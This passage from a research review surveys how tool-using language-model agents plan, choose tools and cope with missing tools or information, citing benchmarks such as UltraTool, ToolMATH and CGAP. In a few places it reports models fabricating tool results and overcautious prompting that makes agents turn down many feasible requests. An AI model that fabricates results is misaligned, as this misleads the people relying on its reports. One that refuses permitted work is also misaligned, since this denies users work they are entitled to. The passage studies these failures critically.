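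Software compared each failed plan with the reference to find the first difference. Across 8,523 failures, the first error was a wrong tool in 48.8%, a parameter-binding error in 35.8% and a structural error in 15.4%. Parameter binding covers the inputs and outputs of each call, including references to earlier steps. Structural errors were mostly unnecessary steps at the end or plans that stopped too soon. Invalid formatting caused at most 0.2% of the failures under any planning method.

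The first figure includes errors other than confusion between similar tools. If a model adds an unnecessary step near the beginning, every later tool is out of place, and the software will usually record a wrong tool. The software also checks the tool before the arguments, so it counts a step with both wrong only as a wrong tool.

Wrong arguments often came with other mistakes. When models wrote their plans without reasoning first, the first error was a parameter-binding error in about 19% of all plans, but only about 8% of plans had the right tools throughout and still failed. More than half of the plans in the first group must therefore also have had a wrong tool later on, or the wrong number or numbering of steps, so correcting the arguments alone would not have fixed them.

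Longer plans were much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, was almost perfect on tasks with one call but got 53% to 61% right on tasks with four, depending on the method. Nobody ran the rejected plans, so some might have worked. In 32 tasks the plan branches, and a model that took the branches in a different order would be marked wrong even if the order made no difference.

The researchers compared five ways of producing a plan. In direct planning, the model writes the plan immediately, while with chain of thought it reasons first. Tree of thoughts generates several candidates and has a model vote for the best. RAP (reasoning via planning) runs a longer search in which the model rates partial plans. The fifth method is ReAct, but no tools run here, so the model makes up its own observations. The table's first column of figures gives the average percentage of plans that were fully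 correct, and the others break down the failures by first error.

| Method | Correct plans | Wrong tool | Parameter binding | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 44.9 | 50.4 | 34.6 | 15.0 |
| Chain of thought | 51.4 | 54.6 | 31.7 | 13.7 |
| Tree of thoughts | 46.9 | 52.3 | 31.0 | 16.7 |
| RAP | 41.2 | 32.2 | 50.1 | 17.7 |
| ReAct | 54.3 | 58.2 | 28.7 | 13.1 |

ReAct had the highest average but was the best method for only five of the 14 models, three of them small models from the Ministral family. Ministral-14B got 50.6% of plans right with ReAct, 33.5% with chain of thought and 20.2% with direct planning. GPT-5.4 did best with RAP (65.7%), and Gemini did best with tree of thoughts (73.4%), although chain of thought was less than a percentage point behind. Chen and colleagues suggest that search helps only models that can reliably judge a half-finished plan.

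The prompts also differed in their number of worked examples, which could explain much of this. Direct planning had none, chain of thought and tree of thoughts had two each, RAP had three and ReAct had four. One of the ReAct examples shows a complete chain for predicting floods. Small models often depend heavily on examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the examples. Giving every method the same four examples would have been a fairer test.

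### Planning in functions before choosing tools

If choosing the wrong tool is the most common first error, the timing of that choice matters. In *PEARL* (2026), the planner chooses tools as it writes the plan, which lists sub-tasks in plain language, each paired with a tool. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), the plan also includes the arguments for each call and the reason for making it. Other systems choose the tool later.

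You, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ToolLIFT*, have the model plan in terms of functions, meaning general jobs such as looking something up or converting a file. A language model first separates each tool's description into what the tool does and the subject area it belongs to. Software then sorts the tools into 30 groups by what they do. From records of past tool use, it counts how often one function $c$ came directly before another, $c'$, and turns the counts into weights:

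$$w(c,c') = \frac{n(c \to c')}{\sum_{c''} n(c \to c'')}$$

Suppose that the next step after looking up an entry was following a relation 60 times and making a comparison 40 times. These steps then get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which the planner receives as hints. The planner writes the whole workflow as a list of functions. For the example question, the list might be two lookups, a relation and a comparison, whichever database the agent is using. A second stage picks a tool for each function and fills in the arguments. A new tool joins the group it most resembles, so the planner can use it without any record of its past use.

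The second stage also has to mark each argument as a direct value or a reference to an earlier result. In training, the model gets no reward for an argument of the wrong kind, and a reference has to match exactly. A direct value gets partial credit for words it shares with the right answer. If the right value is "number of employees" and the model writes "employees", it gets half the credit, although a strict database would return nothing. Still, on one set of tasks with new tools, 5.5% of arguments had the wrong source with this reward, compared with 10.2% with a reward for exact matches only.

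With Llama-3.1-8B, ToolLIFT was about 1.4 points more accurate than the best competing method on two sets of tasks with familiar tools. On three sets with new tools, it led by 3.2 to 4.9 points. You et al. then removed parts of the system. The table shows accuracy in percent on one set with familiar tools, HuggingFace, and one with new tools, DailyLifeAPIs.

| Version | Familiar tools | New tools |
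|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 77.44 | 69.30 |
| Without the function weights | 76.05 | 60.92 |
| Without the workflow planner | 75.58 | 55.29 |
| Second stage trained only on perfect workflows | 75.43 | 53.57 |

Removing the workflow planner lowered accuracy by about two points with familiar tools and 14 with new ones. This fits the idea that a general plan carries over to tools the model hasn't seen. But 14 points probably overstates the value of planning, because the complete system scored 4.7 points higher on the new tools than ToolRL (64.61%), a competing method that trains the model to call tools without a separate workflow planner.

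In normal training, about a fifth of the workflows given to the second stage contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing or unnecessary function, and the model had to write the correct calls anyway. Without this practice, the system did slightly worse than it did with no workflow planner at all (last row of the table), so the plan helped only when the model carrying it out had learned to correct it.

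ToolLIFT's plans are lists of function labels, so they are general, as English plans can be, but not written in English. The scores measure whether the calls and arguments were correct, not whether an agent completed a task with them.

### Plain words instead of JSON

The format of a tool call can affect accuracy with or without a plan. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) let models choose tools without writing JSON. The model read one message to a customer-service or mental-health assistant, wrote a short thought, and then listed every available tool with YES or NO beside it. A simple program read the list to find which tools to run. The paper compared this method with each model's built-in structured tool calling.

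Across 6,400 trials with ten models, the new method raised accuracy from 69.1% to 87.5%. Open-weight models gained 26.1 percentage points and the others 10.6. The method also used 31.4% fewer tokens, because the tool descriptions were shorter in plain text.

This method changes how the model chooses a tool but doesn't add a plan. The model doesn't order steps or pass results between calls, and it couldn't have in these trials, because each was a single turn and none of the tools took arguments. The `employee_counts` problem, for instance, could not arise. An agent with a written plan could use either format to choose its tools.

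Besides changing the format, the new prompt told the model to think first, made it consider every tool by name, and left the reply to the user for a separate step. Any of these changes might have helped. Johnson and colleagues didn't test a JSON version with the same short thought and a true or false value for every tool, which would have isolated the effect of the format.

*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, July 2026) reports a replication with 14 models and 8,560 trials. Accuracy rose from 47.4% with structured calls to 62.3% with plain language, and 11 of the models improved. Structured calls caused 755 errors, compared with 51 for plain language.

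Two models produced 627 of those 755 errors. One was Mistral 7B, which has no built-in tool calling, and the other was a Qwen model whose structured calls nearly always failed. Somma and colleagues scored both as 0% with structured calls. The average gain across the other 12 models is about 8.5 points, or about five if Claude Sonnet 4 is also left out. That model scored 18.8% with structured calls in the replication but 85% in the original study, so the low score was probably caused by how the researchers connected to it.

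Kimi K2's results changed almost as much, from a gain of 50 points in the original study to a loss of 0.6 in the replication. GPT-5 gained 1.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 33.7, though Gemini's data were incomplete. So the replication supports plain language as a fallback for models that handle structured calls badly. There is much less reason to expect a gain for recent models trained heavily on structured calls.

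A result from *DisasterBench* also suggests that reasoning can interfere with formatted output. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 57.9% of plans right when it wrote them directly but only 36.1% when it reasoned first. With the same reasoning prompt and a setting that forces JSON output, it got 62.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that long written reasoning had disrupted the structured plan. However, nearly all the plans were already valid JSON without this setting, and the errors were in the arguments, so the setting can't have helped just by repairing syntax. It may have stopped the model from writing its reasoning before the plan, in which case the worked examples in the prompt could explain the improvement over direct planning.

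Formatting was a much bigger obstacle in January 2024. Among the 14 models UltraTool tested, those that produced valid JSON more often also scored higher overall. Some of that correlation was inevitable, because every part of the benchmark except planning required JSON.

### Searching a large toolset one step at a time

An agent with thousands of tools can't fit all their descriptions into its prompt, so it has to search for the tools it needs. The user's whole question can be a poor search query. For example, "Which company has more employees, Google or the parent company of Instagram?" shares more words with the description of a staff directory than with the description of a tool that looks up who owns a company. The plan step "Find out which company owns Instagram" matches the ownership tool much better. ToolQP, one of the methods in the ToolSearcher comparison, searches with sub-tasks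 like this one.

ProTIP, a 2023 method, worked through a request piece by piece without writing out the steps. It represented the request and each tool as a list of numbers. After finding one tool, it subtracted that tool's numbers from the request's and searched again with the result.

Tool-Planner (2025) instead groups similar tools into toolkits. If a tool fails, the agent can try another from the same toolkit before it changes the plan. In tests by You and colleagues, Tool-Planner's success depended heavily on the model. It got 21.8% of the DailyLifeAPIs tasks right with Llama-3.1-8B and 44.2% with Qwen2.5-7B.

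A plan step also needs to be specific to make a good search query. "Compare the two" could match tools for comparing prices, files or photographs, while "compare the two companies by number of employees" rules most of them out.

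## What happens when a needed tool is missing

A specific search can also show that a toolset has a gap. If the agent searches for a tool that reports how many employees a company has and finds only tools for comparing prices and looking up staff, the toolset may not include one.

Suppose the database agent in the running example has lost `QueryAttr`, `SelectBetween` and every other tool that reads employee figures. It can still find Google and Instagram and follow the relation from Instagram to Meta, but it can't look up how many people Google or Meta employs.

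### What the agent can do instead

The agent might call a tool it has invented, such as `GetEmployeeCount`. This is always a mistake, but it often does little harm, because the software rejects the unknown name and the agent can try something else. It is much worse if the model also makes up a result and continues from there.

Misusing a similar tool is harder to detect. If the agent counted only the employees with their own entries in the database, the calls would succeed, but the totals would be far too low.

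The agent could answer from memory, which is defensible here because the question only asks which company is larger, and Google has had far more employees than Meta for years. The agent should still say that it hasn't checked. Memory is a poor source for this month's exact figures, and it can't replace a tool that performs an action, such as making a payment.

If there is another way to get the data, using it is usually best. A web search could find both companies' annual reports. If the agent can run code, it could also build a tool that downloads the reports and extracts the figures. Building a tool takes longer and can introduce new mistakes, so it makes most sense when the agent will need the tool again. It would be wrong to build one if somebody had removed the original to keep the agent away from the data.

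The agent should ask the user when the user can easily provide what's missing, for example by granting access to another database, or when a wrong guess would cause serious problems. If nothing else works, the agent should report that it can't finish the task and pass on what it has found, in this case that Instagram's parent is Meta.

### How a plan can expose a gap or hide it

If the agent planned without the tool list, the step "Find out how many people that company employs" has no match among the remaining tools, and the agent can discover this before it makes any calls. Finding this out early matters more when calls have consequences. For example, an agent booking a trip should learn that it has no hotel tool before it pays for a flight that the traveller can't cancel.

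But a plan exposes a missing tool only if something compares its steps with the available tools. An executor that treats every line as an instruction may pick the nearest tool instead, and later steps will then depend on a bad result. The plan's format can also prevent the planner from responding appropriately to a missing tool. The original ReWOO planner can write only tool calls, so it can't ask the user a question or decline a task. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had to add "ask" and "cannot do" steps when they adapted ReWOO for tasks with missing tools, because it was certain to fail without them.

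A planner that sees the tool list is less likely to write an impossible step, but its plan may hide the gap.

### Matching steps to tools

In UltraTool, Huang and colleagues directly test how well a model can compare a plan's steps with the available tools. The model receives a correct reference plan and eight tools, which may not include all the ones it needs. For each step that requires a tool, it must say whether one of the eight is suitable. The table shows some of the English results from 2024, in percent. For comparison, the last column shows results from a separate test in which the model had to choose the right tool, which was always among the eight.

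| Model | Steps judged correctly | Whole plans judged correctly | Right tool chosen for a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 44.52 | 25.50 | 53.66 |
| Qwen-72B | 51.15 | 30.90 | 84.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.26 | 33.10 | 82.20 |
| GPT-4 | 75.18 | 56.10 | 88.69 |

GPT-4 judged about three quarters of the steps correctly but made at least one mistake in 44% of the plans. When a suitable tool existed, Qwen-72B chose it for 84% of steps, but it was little better than chance at judging whether one existed. Some of the low scores may reflect badly formatted answers, which count as wrong. Even so, a model that is good at choosing tools can be bad at noticing when none fits.

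The scores don't distinguish between failing to notice that a tool is missing and wrongly concluding that one is. The first mistake will probably lead a model to misuse a tool, while the second may lead it to give up on a task it could have finished.

In the tool-creation test, the model again gets the reference plan and an incomplete toolset, and must describe each missing tool. In the example, the missing tool might be `get_employee_count`, which takes a company's name and returns a number. GPT-4 grades the description on its format, accuracy, reasonableness, executability and richness of detail. GPT-4 itself scored 61.17 out of 100, Qwen-72B 57.98 and GPT-3.5 51.83.

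These descriptions contain no working code, so a high score doesn't mean the model could have built the tool. An agent could send such a description to a developer, but it would still have no employee figures. Because every model starts from the reference plan, neither test shows whether models notice gaps when they write their own plans or none at all.

### Missing tools and missing information

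A request can also be impossible to fulfil because the user has left out necessary information. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) compared this problem with missing tools in *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?* They started with requests from two benchmarks, APIBank and ToolBench, that the available tools could handle. In 900 cases they replaced the needed tools with similar but unsuitable ones. In 710 they removed information that a tool required. In the running example, this could leave the request "Which company has more employees, Google or the parent company?" Two of the researchers checked the altered requests and discarded any that the tools could still handle.

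Models saw original and altered requests and had to say whether they could fulfil each with the tools provided. GPT-4o-mini was best at recognising when tools were missing, with 88.8% of its answers correct on APIBank and 77.7% on ToolBench, whose tools come from real online services. People answering a sample of the APIBank questions scored 81.1%, so some cases must be hard to judge.

Missing information was harder for most models. On ToolBench, GPT-4o scored 74.5%, but five of the ten models scored between 49% and 52% because they almost always claimed they could go ahead.

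Asking a model whether it has the tools it needs may itself help it notice that one is missing. When Yang and colleagues instead let GPT-4 continue the conversation and checked whether it called a tool, its accuracy on APIBank cases with a missing tool fell from 87.9% to 80.5%.

Models could also notice a problem but give the wrong reason for it. When GPT-3.5 recognised that a request lacked information, GPT-4 judged only 48% of its explanations to be right. A common mistake was to say that no suitable tool existed. An agent that made this mistake would report that it could not do the task when it only needed to ask the user for the missing information.

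### A prompt that checks before calling

Yang and colleagues then tried a prompt called Structured Verification. The model states the user's goal, lists the data or functions it needs, looks for a tool that provides each, and checks whether the user has supplied enough information. The first two steps resemble a plan of what the task needs.

When information was missing, the prompt raised accuracy for all six models on both benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ToolBench, for example, rose from 57.6% to 75.9%. When a tool was missing, accuracy rose in six of the 12 comparisons and fell in the other six. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both did worse with the prompt on both benchmarks.

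The prompt probably made the models too cautious. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on absent tools in ToolBench fell from 77.7% to 69.6%, but its F1 score for spotting impossible requests rose slightly. These figures imply that the share of impossible requests it caught rose from roughly 60% to 90%, while the share of feasible requests it turned down rose from less than a tenth to about half. That trade-off may be acceptable for an agent that makes payments, but it would make an agent that answers questions nearly useless.

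The models, all from 2024 or earlier, made only yes-or-no judgements, and no agent then attempted the tasks, so the experiment can't show how many more tasks an agent would finish with the prompt.

Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, tested the same two problems with 1,749 examples and 906 tools. All the models except Claude struggled to recognise missing tools or information. The researchers also let a person supply missing information or stand in for a tool that didn't work during the task. This helped when the request was incomplete but made little difference when a complex tool was broken, presumably because a user can easily say which company they meant but can't do the work of a complicated tool by hand.

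### Mathematics with the wrong tools

ToolMATH, the benchmark that turns steps from worked solutions into Python tools, has a setting that replaces all the intended tools with distractors. In the main comparison, Choi and colleagues gave the models five distractors from the same branch of mathematics as the problem. The table compares this setting with one in which the models had only the intended tools. "Calls" is the percentage of problems for which the model made at least one valid tool call.

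| Model | Accuracy, intended tools | Accuracy, distractors only | Calls, intended tools | Calls, distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 65.6 | 15.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.2 | 98.9 | 5.4 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 | 49.8 | 86.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama3-8B | about 22 | 8.1 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 56.3 | 89.1 | 69.0 |

(Llama's 22% is worked out from its accuracy on problems with and without tool calls.)

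Claude-4.6 mostly stopped calling tools when the useful ones were gone and solved the problems itself. Llama3-8B called tools slightly more often than before, although the remaining ones were unsuitable, and its accuracy fell to 8.1%. Either it failed to detect that they were unsuitable or it couldn't solve the problems without tools.

The figures for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen in this condition should be read with some caution. Each model's reported overall accuracy is higher than both its accuracy when it called a tool and its accuracy when it didn't, which is impossible.

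Choi and colleagues also measured how many of the problems that a model solved with the intended tools it could still solve with only distractors from other branches of mathematics:

$$\frac{\text{problems solved in both conditions}}{\text{problems solved with the intended tools}}$$

Qwen still solved 65% of the problems it had solved before, GPT-4o-mini 60% and Llama 9%. For Qwen, this suggests a larger disruption than the small fall in its overall accuracy does.

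A distractor can also provide another valid way to solve a problem. In one problem, Qwen had to calculate $2a + 3b$ for the complex numbers $a = 2 - i$ and $b = -1 + i$. It had no tool for complex numbers, but it had one for adding two-dimensional vectors. It wrote $a$ as $[2, -1]$ and $b$ as $[-1, 1]$, added them repeatedly to get $[1, 1]$, and gave the correct answer, $1 + i$. This works because complex numbers add the same way as vectors.

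### Why mathematics understates the problem

A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so a strong model can do without tools. Claude's 97.8% therefore shows that it can recover when a missing tool would only have saved it work. The result is weak evidence about questions where the tool is the only source of information, such as how many people Meta employs this month.

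The scoring is also unusual because the agent gets credit only for finishing with the correct numerical answer. It gets none for correctly reporting that a tool is missing, which might be the best response in the employee example.

On the benchmark's hard set, Choi and colleagues found a much larger gap between having the intended tools and having only distractors or none, especially on long chains. Of the 35 questions with seven or more hops, GPT-4o-mini answered 2 correctly without tools and 16 with the intended tools and a plan. Llama went from 1 to 15, and Qwen from 5 to 26. The hard set still consists of mathematics problems, so it tests the loss of a necessary calculation rather than a necessary fact.

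### Searching for a plan that may not exist

If models are unreliable at noticing gaps, ordinary software could do some of the checking. In CGAP, the system that Shrestha and colleagues built, software turns each tool's description into an action with preconditions and effects. A language model turns the request into goals, and a search program looks for actions that reach them. If $s$ is the set of facts that are true now, the program can use action $a$ when all its preconditions are in $s$. Afterwards, the facts are

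$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ contains the facts that the action makes false and $\text{add}(a)$ those it makes true.

Suppose one tool takes a company's name and returns its ID, and another takes the ID and returns the number of employees. If the user supplies a name, the program can plan to call the first tool and then the second. If the first tool is missing, nothing can produce the ID. The program tries every situation it can reach, then reports that no plan exists. If it examines 2,048 situations before finishing the search, it stops and reports only that it reached its limit, because a plan might still exist.

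If the employee-count tool itself is missing, the language model has to detect this, rather than the search program. The model matches each requested result to a tool and lists any request that no tool can serve. If it wrongly matches the employee-count request to a staff directory, the search program may find a valid plan for the wrong task. CGAP's proof therefore covers missing tools in the middle of a chain better than a missing tool at the end.

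The proof also depends on the tool descriptions. CGAP treats `lat` and `latitude` as different unless somebody has specified that they are the same, so it could wrongly report that a task is impossible. Shrestha and colleagues haven't measured how often the search proves that a request has no plan.

CGAP was tested on tasks with missing tools, using the model gpt-oss-20b. One version of the system replaces only the search program, using a language model to write the list of actions instead.

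| Tasks | Ordinary agent | CGAP, model writes the plan | CGAP, search program plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, needed tool missing | 34.2 | 55.8 | 63.6 |
| BFCL, needed function missing | 36 | 44 | 52 |

The ToolSandbox score measures how closely the agent's run matches a set of milestones, and the BFCL score is the percentage of 50 conversations that the agent completed correctly. Each eight-point gain on BFCL represents only four more correct conversations, so chance could explain it.

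The first two columns come closest to comparing agents with and without a self-written plan when a tool is missing. But besides planning, CGAP lists unsupported requests, requires a source for every argument, and checks each result against the request, and any of these could account for the gain. Its plans are also lists of action names, with no description in ordinary language.

The last two columns better isolate the effect of the search program because only the planner differs between them. Across all ToolSandbox tasks, replacing the search with a model-written plan lowered scores by 16.8 points with gpt-oss-20b but only 4.8 with GPT-5 mini. On the other benchmarks, the replacement made no clear difference with GPT-5 mini. A better model may therefore need less help ordering the calls, though Shrestha and colleagues don't report GPT-5 mini's results separately for missing tools.

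In other ablations (tests with one part of the system removed), dropping the rule that every argument needs a source lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 3.6 to 5.4 points, depending on the benchmark. When a tool is missing, this rule stops the model from inventing a company ID to make the next call. It doesn't apply to the final reply, where the model could still state an employee figure from memory.

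### A feasibility check before acting

For agents that operate a desktop computer, the missing tool may be a program or a feature of one. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by the openJiuwen team at Huawei, describes an agent that checks whether a task is possible before changing anything. In a separate read-only stage, the agent loads notes about the relevant applications and inspects the files and programs the task mentions. If it stops the task as impossible, it must give evidence and a reason.

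The check separates requests for a result from requests for a capability. If a user wants a smaller picture, the agent can use any program that will shrink it. If the user wants a particular editor to do something it can't do, a script that produces the same picture doesn't complete the task. In the employee example, the user wants a result, so a web search is a fair substitute for the database tool.

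With Claude Opus 5, the complete agent scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 361 desktop tasks. The team then removed the checking stage on 50 of the tasks, 14 of them impossible. The agent had scored 50 out of 50 with the checking stage and scored 47 without it. It still recognised all 14 impossible tasks, and the three it failed were possible.

In one of these, the user wanted a RAW photograph converted to JPEG using only the image editor GIMP. GIMP reported that it had no loader for RAW files, and the agent declared the task impossible, although earlier runs had completed it. In the other two, the agent missed conventions that it would have found in the application notes, such as which folder "the current directory" meant.

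The check may therefore have prevented one false alarm, but there is no evidence that it helped the agent recognise impossible tasks. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the notes, which the team removed along with the check. Each version ran only once, so the three-task difference could be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 had no trouble with these 14 tasks, so a weaker model might gain more from the check.

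### Whether more reasoning leads to more invented tools

Thinking longer can make a model more likely to call a tool that doesn't exist, though it should also give the model more chances to notice that the tool is missing. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that tool hallucination rose as a model's reasoning was strengthened, whether through reinforcement learning, training on another model's outputs, or switching on a reasoning mode. Even training on mathematics, without any tools, increased it. Further tests linked the increase more closely to the reasoning itself than to reinforcement learning in general.

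This fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that some reasoning models made up results. A written plan could encourage the same behavior, since the planner has to write about results that don't exist yet. But *The Reasoning Trap* compares ways of training and running models, and a short plan in the prompt may have different effects.

More reasoning doesn't always make a model more eager to use tools. When Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to reason briefly before answering, its accuracy on absent tools in ToolBench fell from 77.7% to 64.5%, but its F1 score barely changed. This implies that it was refusing too many requests it could fulfill, rather than making up tools for those it couldn't. GPT-5, a reasoning model, called a tool on only 0.3% of ToolMATH's problems when all the tools were distractors. The effect of reasoning probably depends on what the model's training rewarded.

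### Planning and missing tools in the same experiment

No study seems to vary both whether agents plan in natural language and whether a needed tool is missing, while keeping everything else the same. Choi and colleagues compared agents with and without a plan only when the intended tools were present, and every agent in their missing-tool tests wrote a plan. In UltraTool, every model receives the reference plan. Yang and colleagues varied a prompt that resembles planning, but their models didn't carry out the tasks. Shrestha and colleagues come closest, but their agents differ in too many other ways.

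A clean experiment would need four conditions: an agent with and without a self-written plan, each with a complete toolset and with one necessary tool removed. If $S$ is the share of tasks that the agent handles correctly, the effect of interest is

$$(S_{\text{plan, missing}} - S_{\text{no plan, missing}}) - (S_{\text{plan, complete}} - S_{\text{no plan, complete}})$$

If plans expose gaps, they should help more when a tool is missing, which would give a positive result. A negative result would suggest that plans commit agents to steps they can't perform. The experimenters could separate the two explanations further by having some agents write the plan before seeing the tool list and others after.

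The scoring would have to count an honest report or a sensible question as correct when the agent has no other way to complete the task. It would also have to record how often agents give up on possible tasks, because an agent could do well on the missing-tool tasks just by refusing everything.
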